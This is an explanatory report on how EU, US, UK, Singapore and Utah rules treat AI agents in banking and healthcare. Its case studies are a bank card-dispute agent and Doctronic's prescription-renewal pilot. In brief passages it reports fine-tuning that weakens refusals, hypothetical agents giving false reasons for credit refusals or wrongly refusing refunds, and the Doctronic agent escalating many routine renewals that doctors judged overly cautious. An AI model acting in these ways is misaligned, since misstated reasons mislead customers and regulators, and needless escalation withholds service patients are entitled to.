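One third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, almost 7,000 times the bank's total. The bank would need about 350 million loan files to reach that threshold. Training on EnergyGPT's 1.8 billion fragments takes about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per pass, and the threshold is nearly 400 times higher.

A firm that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines containing the test are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The July amendment did not change the test.

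So the bank has no duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, but it is still the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the agent's purpose. A firm that checked only the compute test would miss this. The test is also a poor guide to safety, since fine-tuning on a dataset far too small to reach the compute threshold can still weaken a model's refusals.

### Agreeing changes in advance in the US

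In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. A manufacturer must normally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Reviews can take months, which delays updates to a model that could improve every time it trains on new data.

In December 2022, Congress allowed medical device manufacturers to seek authorisation for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its intended changes in the original submission, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new submission.

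The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on AI devices recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a model have three parts. The first describes each change specifically enough for the manufacturer to test it. The second is a protocol that sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, judge the results and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

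For example, the plan for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow yearly retraining on scans from new hospitals. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 90% of strokes on scans kept out of training, to do no worse than the old version on any type of scanner, and to raise no more false alarms. It would also describe how hospitals will learn about the update. If the retrained model finds 93% of strokes overall but does worse than the old version on one type of scanner, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

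Changes made under the plan must keep the device within its intended use, so the stroke software could not be extended to detect tumours. To relax the 90% requirement, the manufacturer will generally need a new submission for the plan itself. If the manufacturer or a competitor seeks clearance for another device by comparing it with this one, they must use the version the FDA originally authorised, so that standards don't slip gradually with each update.

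A generative model fits this arrangement less well. Stroke software gives one of two answers, which the manufacturer can compare with a confirmed diagnosis, but a model that advises patients in free text can go wrong in ways the protocol doesn't list. Repeating the same fine-tuning can also give different results, so the manufacturer would have to test every version it intended to release.

Plans should work better for narrow changes to a generative system. A manufacturer could specify yearly retraining of a model that sorts patients' messages into six fixed categories, with a minimum accuracy for each category and a stricter limit on missed emergencies. The plan could also cover replacing the clinical guidelines that an agent retrieves. Moving to a new base model is much harder to describe in advance because the manufacturer cannot know how a future model will differ from the current one.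 Giving an agent a new power, such as changing a dose instead of suggesting the change, would probably alter its intended use, which no plan could cover.

The EU's definition of a substantial modification allows similar planning because it excludes changes that the provider foresaw in the initial assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act expressly allows changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write that assessment. A bank assessing its own credit-scoring agent may be tempted to write a broad plan because, unlike an American device maker, it doesn't need a regulator to approve the plan beforehand. A vague plan could still fail later if an authority found that the bank had listed a change without examining its effects.

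### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier may retrain or replace the model behind a bank's agent without the bank doing anything. The bank then runs a different version from the one it assessed.

The bank cannot rely on the rules for general-purpose models to learn of an update. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that when the original developer trains a model further, the result counts as part of the same model's lifecycle and never as a new model, however much computation the training uses. The one-third test applies only when other firms modify the model.

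When the model inside a high-risk system changes, the system's provider has to decide whether the change is a substantial modification. If the bank bought a complete credit-scoring system, the provider is the seller. A bank that built the system on a supplier's model has to decide for itself, even though it did not make the change and may not have noticed it. Schnurr concludes that when a vendor's new model significantly affects accuracy, the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such a change. A sentence stating that the supplier may update its model would be weak evidence that anyone had anticipated the consequences.

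Much therefore depends on the contract. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. The European Union's July amendment expressly includes suppliers of AI models and allows fines for breaches. But Schnurr finds that the Act has few rules on how companies should notify each other of changes. A bank should ask for a fixed version, notice before any replacement, and enough time to test the new model while the old one keeps running. It should also run the same set of test cases regularly, in case the supplier changes the model without notice.

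American device makers have less flexibility. The manufacturer is responsible for the finished device, including parts it buys, so a supplier's new model is a change to the device. A change control plan could cover the replacement only if the manufacturer can test the new model before patients encounter it, which is impossible if the supplier swaps models overnight. Even a fixed version offers limited protection, because the supplier may eventually withdraw it, and the manufacturer would then have to seek a new clearance or take its product off the market. A manufacturer that runs an open model on its own computers avoids this risk but has to fix the model's faults itself.

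Updating one system can also cause problems in others that use its output. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker retrains it on newer patients, which improves its accuracy for elderly people. The maker's change control plan covers the update, so the update probably does not count as a substantial modification. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, and the other two systems may receive scores outside the range their makers tested. If the new scores are lower, the ward system could raise alarms later for the same patient, although nobody has changed that system. Each maker may have met its own obligations, and the hospital may be the only party able to test the three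 systems together.

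## What do financial regulators ask of a bank that uses agents?

US regulators have very few requirements specific to banks' use of agents. Their joint guidance on models does not cover agents, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) wrote its framework on agents for its own examiners, not for banks. Older laws on payments, lending and discrimination apply whatever technology a bank uses, and an agent can easily break them. Regulators in Britain and Singapore have written broader guidance.

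### What the 2011 guidance assumed

Banks have long used statistical models to estimate risks such as a borrower's chance of default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many relied on models that underestimated how often losses would occur together. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, blames the losses partly on the lack of independent challenge to those models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, to prevent a repeat. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

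SR 11-7 described model risk management, in which a bank lists its models, has each one validated by people who did not build it, monitors how the models perform and documents the work. The bank puts more effort into models that could do more harm. For what regulators call effective challenge, validators need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough influence to get them fixed.

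Suppose a model gives 10,000 borrowers an average 2% chance of defaulting within a year, so the bank expects about 200 defaults. If 310 borrowers default, either the model was wrong or the economy has changed, and the bank has to review the model either way.

This check works because the model produces a number that the bank can later compare with what happened. The card-dispute agent produces letters, decisions and payments, and the bank may never learn whether the customer made the $180 payment. If the agent wrongly refuses 50 claims and only four customers object, the bank may count four errors. The guidance also assumes that models are stable and that their decisions can be retraced, and agents fit those assumptions poorly, as Sharma pointed out.

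### The 2026 replacement leaves agents out

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge but lets each bank tailor them to its own risks. The work a model requires depends on its purpose and on how much of the business relies on it. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for changes that would make it material. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

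They also narrowed the definition of a model. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that a model must now be complex, and that the definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The same footnote tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell therefore concludes that general risk management expectations still apply to these tools.

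The exclusion means that the guidance covers only part of the card-dispute system. Suppose the agent uses a conventional fraud model to estimate how likely it is that the customer made the payment, then proposes a credit, which the payment software compares with the $500 ceiling. The guidance covers the fraud model, but it excludes the agent as agentic AI and the ceiling as a fixed rule. A validator who kept strictly to the guidance would test the fraud score but not how the agent uses it. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a small language model fine-tuned only to sort messages into categories, since developers build it from a generative model but use it like an ordinary classifier.

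The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank could therefore skip validating a fraud model without penalty, but the agencies could act if the untested model led it to refuse valid claims unlawfully.

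Several of the principles suit agents anyway. The guidance recommends further analysis when a bank uses a model beyond its original purpose, which would be sensible if the bank wanted its card-dispute agent to also handle disputed loan payments. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. It also recommends that banks validate products they buy, even when the supplier withholds the code and data. A bank that rents a language model would mostly do this by testing the model's behaviour, because it cannot inspect how the supplier trained it.

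The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would soon request public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4, 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54). It covers national banks' use of AI in areas including lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. AI helped prepare the document, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

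The OCC tells examiners to look at how AI contributes to each existing category of risk, rather than treat AI as a separate category. For example, an agent that wrongly refuses refunds creates a compliance risk, and one that approves bad loans creates a credit risk. A bank does not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk it will accept, or add all its AI risks together.

The framework groups sixteen components into six pillars, with human review and cybersecurity each appearing under two. The questions in the table are examples for the card-dispute agent, not the OCC's wording.

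| Pillar | Components | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May the agent refuse claims, or only pay them? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How badly could a wrong decision hurt a customer? |
| Control | Human approval or monitoring; cybersecurity; legal compliance; customers' privacy; management of data; model risk management | What prevents a credit above $500? |
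| Oversight | Accountability and governance; human approval or monitoring; tracking of performance; transparency and reporting | Which executive is accountable for the agent? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who handles disputes while the agent is suspended? |
| Assurance | Testing; records that an auditor can check; risks from suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the ceiling worked last month? |

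Morrison Foerster summarises what examiners may look for. Under the first pillar, a bank may record what the agent is for, what it is not for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what it can do, and when a person must review its work or suspend the agent. The bank may revisit this record after a material change. The record for the card-dispute agent could fit on two pages. To write it, the bank would have to decide, for example, whether the agent may close a complaint as a routine enquiry.

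The framework applies data governance to both what an agent reads and what it produces. Prompts, outputs and logs can contain a customer's details, so a bank that deletes a customer's file may still hold her address in hundreds of stored tool calls.

Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Suppose the agent handles 50,000 disputes a year and credits the wrong person in ten of them. Those mistakes would lower its overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, so the bank would have to count them separately to notice them.

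The resilience pillar also covers agents that the bank does not own. Customers could have their own AI agents file disputes through the bank's app, and thousands of these agents might file claims on the same morning. The bank would still have to meet the legal deadline for each valid notice of error, so its fallback process has to handle a surge in claims as well as a failure of its own agent.

### The simple agent that can move money

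The OCC suggests that a bank's controls could be stricter where an agent's failure or misuse would do more harm. Its criteria are consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight, so a simple system can be riskier than an advanced one. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

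A bank might use a program with no AI model in it to pay suppliers' invoices at midnight. If someone loads the same file twice and the program pays 3,000 invoices, averaging $400, a second time, the bank will have sent out an extra $1.2 million before anyone arrives at work. A powerful language model that drafts internal reports might make a worse reasoning error, but the error has no effect until someone reads the report and acts on it.

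The example also shows a weakness in sorting systems by their technology. SR 26-2 would not count the payment program as a model because it follows fixed rules. A bank that used its list of models to decide what needed controls would therefore overlook the program.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors could include the effect on customers, whether the bank can reverse the decision, how much the system does on its own, how sensitive its data are, how well anyone can explain its decisions, and which other systems depend on it. Each tier applies to a use rather than a model, so an agent with several uses can need more than one tier.

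When the card-dispute agent issues a $180 credit, the bank risks little money and can often reverse it, so a moderate tier seems reasonable, with spending limits and staff reviewing a sample of the credits. Wrongly refusing a $180 credit is worse, though tiers based only on the amount would treat the two actions the same. The customer may be unable to pay her rent, the bank may be breaking the law, and she may give up without complaining, in which case nobody corrects the mistake.

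Sorting agents by consequence can be difficult because the bank has to foresee the consequences. It might have good reasons to place each of five agents in a low tier, but if all five run on the same supplier's model, the bank loses them all when that supplier's service fails. SR 26-2 recommends that banks consider conventional models individually and together, including any dependencies they share. The OCC does not require this for AI, though reports to management may cover such concentrations. A bank with several agents should check for shared dependencies anyway, and a list of which supplier's model each agent uses would be enough to start.

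### How much weight the framework carries

The OCC's framework creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Accordingly, the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

In practice, a bank that expects an examination has reason to read the questions its examiners may ask. Morrison Foerster presents the framework to its clients as insight into examiners' thinking. The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, had a similar practical influence on a larger scale. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though the agencies had called it guidance.

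But the new framework will probably influence banks less than SR 11-7 did, because the OCC has also limited what examiners can do with their findings. In August 2026, the OCC (2026) told examiners to prioritize material financial risks and substantive violations of law over concerns about policies, process and documentation. It also restricted when they may issue a Matter Requiring Attention, a formal notice of a problem the bank must fix. A proposed rule would distinguish substantive violations from technical ones and let examiners handle the technical ones less formally.

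If a national bank has no written purpose for its agent, an examiner may do no more than ask about it. If the same agent has refused 2,000 refunds without the investigation that Regulation E requires, the examiner can pursue a violation of law without relying on the framework. But missing paperwork often prevents anyone from finding those refusals, so poor logs remain a process concern until somebody discovers what they failed to record.

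The framework also applies only to the OCC's examiners. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC joined in the April guidance, but the OCC issued the November document alone, so a state-chartered bank can't learn from it what its own federal supervisor will ask.

### Too loose, or usefully flexible?

In April, before the OCC published its framework, critics began complaining about a gap. According to American Banker's article, SR 11-7 suited language models badly and applying it rigidly was slowing careful use of them, but the agencies removed that framework without supplying another. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents, and the bank would have to guess what answer they wanted.

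The article is most persuasive on systems with several agents. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner and a validator, but when one agent's output becomes another's input, an error can spread through agents with different owners before anyone notices. The article cites a finding by Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours, but it gives no details of the system tested, so a bank cannot tell whether its own agents would do as badly.

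Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, is more sympathetic to the regulators. It argues that they left agents out because the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks should adapt before the rules arrive. The American Bankers Association, which represents the industry, welcomed the April guidance for creating room for responsible innovation.

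Harker (2026), by contrast, argued in September in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners' existing tools would let them check that AI systems operate safely. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, told Congress that the agency wanted to restore examiners' judgment in place of "arbitrary checklists", according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Touts Progress on New Bank Formation*.

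The November framework addresses some of the criticism by giving examiners a common set of topics, including human oversight, suspension and vendor risk. It still does not specify how many test cases are enough or what error rate is acceptable. Different examiners could therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent at two banks, and neither bank could cite a standard to resolve the disagreement.

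Discretion makes sense for spending limits. No regulator could sensibly set one limit for every agent, since $500 might be generous at a small bank and trivial at a large one. But the OCC could have required a short minimum record of which model version handled a case and which tools the agent called. Any bank can record this, and without it an examiner has little to judge. The requirement wouldn't have slowed anyone down by more than a few days.

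### Giving specific reasons for refusing credit

The OCC's flexibility does not exempt banks from laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. The act's rules, known as Regulation B, would cover an agent that helps decide who gets a loan, but would not normally cover the card-dispute agent, because a refund claim is not an application for credit.

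When a lender refuses a consumer's completed application, it generally has 30 days to notify her. It must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones and describe factors the lender actually used. It is not specific enough to say that she failed the bank's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

A traditional scorecard makes it fairly easy for a bank to explain why it rejected an applicant. Suppose an applicant needs 620 points and gets 585. The bank can see that she lost 40 points for two missed payments and 15 for a short credit history, so it gives those two reasons.

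A language model provides no such breakdown, and its own explanation of a refusal may be wrong. It might cite a short credit history, because refusal letters often do, when the actual cause was a gap in her employment. The letter would then break the rule even though it looked normal.

One solution is to keep the language model out of the decision. The agent collects payslips and checks that the file is complete, a conventional model scores the application, and ordinary software derives the reasons for the decision from the score. The bank then knows which factors affected the score, and the scoring model falls within SR 26-2.

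A bank that lets the agent decide can test the agent's stated reasons. If the stated reason for refusing an applicant is that her income of $38,000 is too low, the bank can run the case again with an income of $60,000 and everything else unchanged. If the agent still refuses her, that reason is suspect, though another problem in the file might have been enough for a refusal by itself. The bank would have to repeat each test several times, because a model's answers can vary between runs. Such tests can expose a false reason but cannot prove that the list of reasons is complete.

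The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to have guidance on how this duty applied to AI. Its Circular 2022-03 covered lenders that used complex algorithms, including AI and machine learning, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. Under the circular, a lender could not use an algorithm so complex that it was unable to give accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists another withdrawn circular, from 2023, on the proper use of the CFPB's sample refusal forms.

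The duty still applies after the circulars were withdrawn, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Banks have lost an official explanation of the rule, and customers will find it harder to quote the circulars against a bank that blames its software. The National Consumer Law Center advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

### Unequal results without intent

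The CFPB changed the discrimination rules in April 2026. Until then, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it falls much harder on a protected group and the lender cannot justify it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since July 21, amends the provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule does not cover the duty to give reasons.

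Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the regulation now expressly states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not create liability for disparate impact. The CFPB had already stopped using the theory in its supervision and enforcement, and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Fine-tuned agents can easily produce unequal results that nobody intended. Suppose a bank trains an agent on past loan decisions, and it learns to mark down applicants who have moved house often. The agent has no data on race, but it approves 62% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants with similar repayment records. The bank would have had to justify this practice under the old rule, but under the new one the gap alone does not break Regulation B. The CFPB is also unlikely to find direct evidence of intent, because no employee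 chose the pattern the model learned.

A bank that makes mortgages, however, can still be liable for disparate impact. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders not to stop testing for it, since the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose that liability. It also advises them to watch for proxy discrimination, such as using an address as a stand-in for race. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the CFPB acknowledges that those other laws have not changed.

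The CFPB's new Regulation B rule may not last. National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Rollback* (2026) reports that several fair housing and advocacy groups sued on May 27 to overturn it. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and that written arguments will continue into January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. A bank that keeps comparing its agent's approval rates across groups will be ready for either result, and the comparison can also reveal that the model has learned a faulty pattern about house moves.

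### Britain and Singapore

CRA says international approaches to model and AI risk are increasingly divergent. EU law, for example, classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Britain has no equivalent category and relies on its existing rules.

Britain also defines models more broadly than the US now does. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, has had model risk principles in force since May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA's definition includes qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, whereas SR 26-2 covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates. An agent's written recommendation to refuse a loan therefore fits the British definition much better. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for important systems that follow fixed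 rules, which could include the midnight payment program.

In November 2025 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines specifically for AI, which would apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover generative AI and agents. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Impact resembles the OCC's consequences, and reliance resembles its transfer of agency. Complexity is the main difference, because the OCC gives technical sophistication little weight.

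Both choices have merit. The invoice program shows why a simple system can deserve strict controls. But complexity affects how easily a bank can find and explain a fault, even when the possible loss is the same. An engineer can read the invoice program's rules in an afternoon and see why it paid twice, while a bank may never learn why a language model refused one applicant and accepted another. Morrison Foerster's list of the OCC's factors includes explainability, so an American examiner can raise much the same concern on that ground.

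## How do health regulators decide what an agent may do without a doctor?

American health regulators have not settled on a method. The FDA reviews medical devices and the states license the people who prescribe drugs, but an agent that renews prescriptions is a product doing a licensed person's job. Utah, the first state to try such an agent, suspended some of its licensing rules for a company called Doctronic, whose agent renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors check every renewal at first and only a sample later.

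### A product doing a licensed person's job

The FDA judges a device by its intended use. Software that flags strokes has to detect strokes but not other conditions, such as depression. A medical licence is much broader. The state checks a doctor's training and exam results, then lets her treat a wide range of patients and relies on her to recognise when a case is beyond her. The licensing board can discipline her if she practises badly.

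These two systems rarely conflict, because a doctor normally stands between the device and the patient. The stroke software, for example, raises an alarm, and a doctor decides how to respond. But when an agent sends a renewal straight to a pharmacy, no doctor reviews it first. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* points out that most state laws on medicine and pharmacy assume that a licensed human issues every prescription.

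Doctronic's executives consider their agent part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Some experts believe it falls under the authority of the FDA, which is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions. The executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. That signal is not a ruling, and Utah can set aside only its own laws, so Doctronic would have a serious problem if the FDA changed its mind.

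The rules depend largely on whether the agent is classed as a medical device or a practitioner. If it were a device, Doctronic would normally have to give the FDA evidence before launch and seek clearance for significant changes, unless the FDA had authorised them in a predetermined change control plan. If it were a practitioner, state boards would oversee it. Their main sanction is taking away a licence, which gives doctors a reason to be careful but would not deter a model, so a state would have to direct the sanction at the company.

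### The FDA's two axes

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The table illustrates both with two drugs on Doctronic's list, an allergy tablet (cetirizine) and a blood thinner (apixaban). These examples are not the FDA's.

| | Error usually minor | Error could be fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves first | Agent proposes renewing cetirizine | Agent proposes renewing apixaban |
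| Agent acts alone | Agent renews cetirizine | Agent renews apixaban |

One agent can fall into all four boxes. It also moves from the upper row to the lower one as soon as doctors stop checking first, even if the model has not changed. A regulator using these axes would therefore have to rate each drug at each level of supervision, instead of rating the agent once. The OCC's criteria for banks lead to much the same conclusion.

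The FDA also raises the idea of testing a device's competency, which could bring its reviews closer to how states judge doctors. But an exam is a weaker test of a model than of a person, because models with similar scores can differ widely in how well they use a document, as Llama and Meditron3 did. A competency test for renewals would need to include awkward cases, such as a patient who forgets to mention a recent hospital stay or whose pill bottle shows an old dose.

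The discussion paper also includes questions about monitoring. An agent that renews prescriptions is difficult to monitor because the harm usually appears somewhere else. For example, a patient with internal bleeding goes to an emergency department, where nobody may know that an agent renewed her blood thinner.

### What Utah waived

Utah's legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can adjust how a rule applies to an AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all three parties signed on October 23 and 24, 2025, despite its title. Renewals began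 that December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

Suppose a patient runs out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She opens an account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle. Software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national database that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The agent then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent medical events. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the agent approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days.

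The agent must escalate the case to a Utah doctor if Surescripts shows a newer dose, if the patient's information conflicts, or if the patient asks for a human. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and may also refer the request to a Doctronic doctor.

For these renewals only, the Division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for practising without a licence. It also relaxed parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to create a medical record for each patient and make it available to them. Relaxing the record requirement is hard to defend, because the agent takes a medical history at every renewal and Doctronic has promised to log every decision point. Producing a record would therefore take little extra work, and it could help the patient's next doctor.

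Under the waiver, the Division also will not discipline a doctor for relying on the agent if she is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. In the last phase of the pilot, a prescription could therefore be issued in a doctor's name without her ever seeing it.

Other laws still apply, including those on privacy, data security and disclosure. A patient harmed by the agent keeps all her legal remedies, and Doctronic must protect the Office and the Division against claims arising from its work. Before the agent discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state. It may not sell her data or use it for advertising, even if anonymised.

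Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests the agent accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. The report also includes complaints and excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must tell the Office about any adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but the agreement does not specify how it should look for them.

The Office and Doctronic can each end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection. This gives the state a much faster remedy than a disciplinary case against a doctor. The agreement initially ran for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) described the service as still operating in mid-November, which suggests that the state extended the agreement.

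### Three phases of review

Doctors check less of the agent's work as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Two published accounts differ from the signed agreement on these numbers. The agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients across the whole list, while Nonalgorithmic puts it at 250 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement also requires doctors to review every decision in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase.

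The difference matters because the list has 192 entries in nine classes. With 250 patients, that is about 1.3 patients per drug. Some patients will renew several drugs, but common ones such as statins will probably make up many of the cases, and a rarer drug could reach phase two before a doctor has checked any of its renewals. A threshold for each class would have required 2,250 patients, including 250 taking drugs that prevent blood clots. That class has only five drugs, but they are among the most dangerous on the list.

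The agreement also doesn't set the score the agent needs to move to the next phase, though it lists what Doctronic will measure, such as how often doctors agree with the agent. Utah did set required scores in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose agent renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's agent on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Even a perfect score on 250 requests would not rule out rare, serious errors.

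The agreement also does not require the pilot to return to phase one after the model is updated. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and says it will use clinical outcomes in training. A retrained agent could therefore act alone because doctors had approved an earlier version's work. The state could still demand other safeguards or end the pilot, but it would first have to know that the model had changed.

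### The first five months

Results for the first five months came out in May 2026, when the pilot was still in phase one. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the agent's decisions. Fierce Healthcare reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the reviewer asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The agent escalated the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

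The actual sample was small, but the percentages are easier to follow when applied to 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Agent recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| Agent recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| Agent recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| Agent escalates, doctor agrees | 193 |
| Agent escalates, doctor finds it overly cautious | 87 |

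The 97% figure is biased in the agent's favour. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the agent, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 cases that the first doctors approved, and had disagreed at the same rate as the first doctors, they would have disagreed with the agent in about 59 of them. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% standard, although the two companies may not measure agreement in the same way.

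Doctors also disagree with each other, so a doctor's disagreement with the agent doesn't always mean the agent was wrong. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed among themselves. This is better evidence of the agent's judgment than of its safety, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to find out that a patient's kidneys were getting worse, the reviewing doctor might not know either, and both would approve the renewal.

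State officials and Doctronic agree that the agent is cautious, but not on whether this is a fault. In its slides, the state calls the caution good. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the agent often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Perfect tuning would turn the 87 unnecessary escalations in the table into renewals. In practice, tuning might also make the agent approve some of the 193 cases that doctors agreed it should escalate, and the company would need new reviews to find out how many.

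### Why did the agent complete so few renewals?

Later figures look much less impressive. From January to September, patients made 2,317 refill requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 (under 26%), according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of data that Doctronic reported to the state. In the earlier cases, the agent had recommended renewal 72% of the time. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the public radio station KUER published them in October.

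Nonalgorithmic does not explain the gap. The two figures may well measure different things. The 72% covers cases in which the agent reached a recommendation, while the 2,317 requests could include people who gave up halfway, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that was not on the list. It is also unclear what it means for the AI to "complete" a renewal in a phase when a doctor approves every one. The approval rate may also have fallen. Monthly counts of how many patients reached each step would show which explanation is right, and the agreement entitles the Office to ask for them.

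If three quarters of requests end up with a doctor or are abandoned, the agent removes far less routine work than one would infer from the 72% figure. A patient who gives up may also go without her medicine, which is the problem the pilot was meant to solve.

### Outside checks

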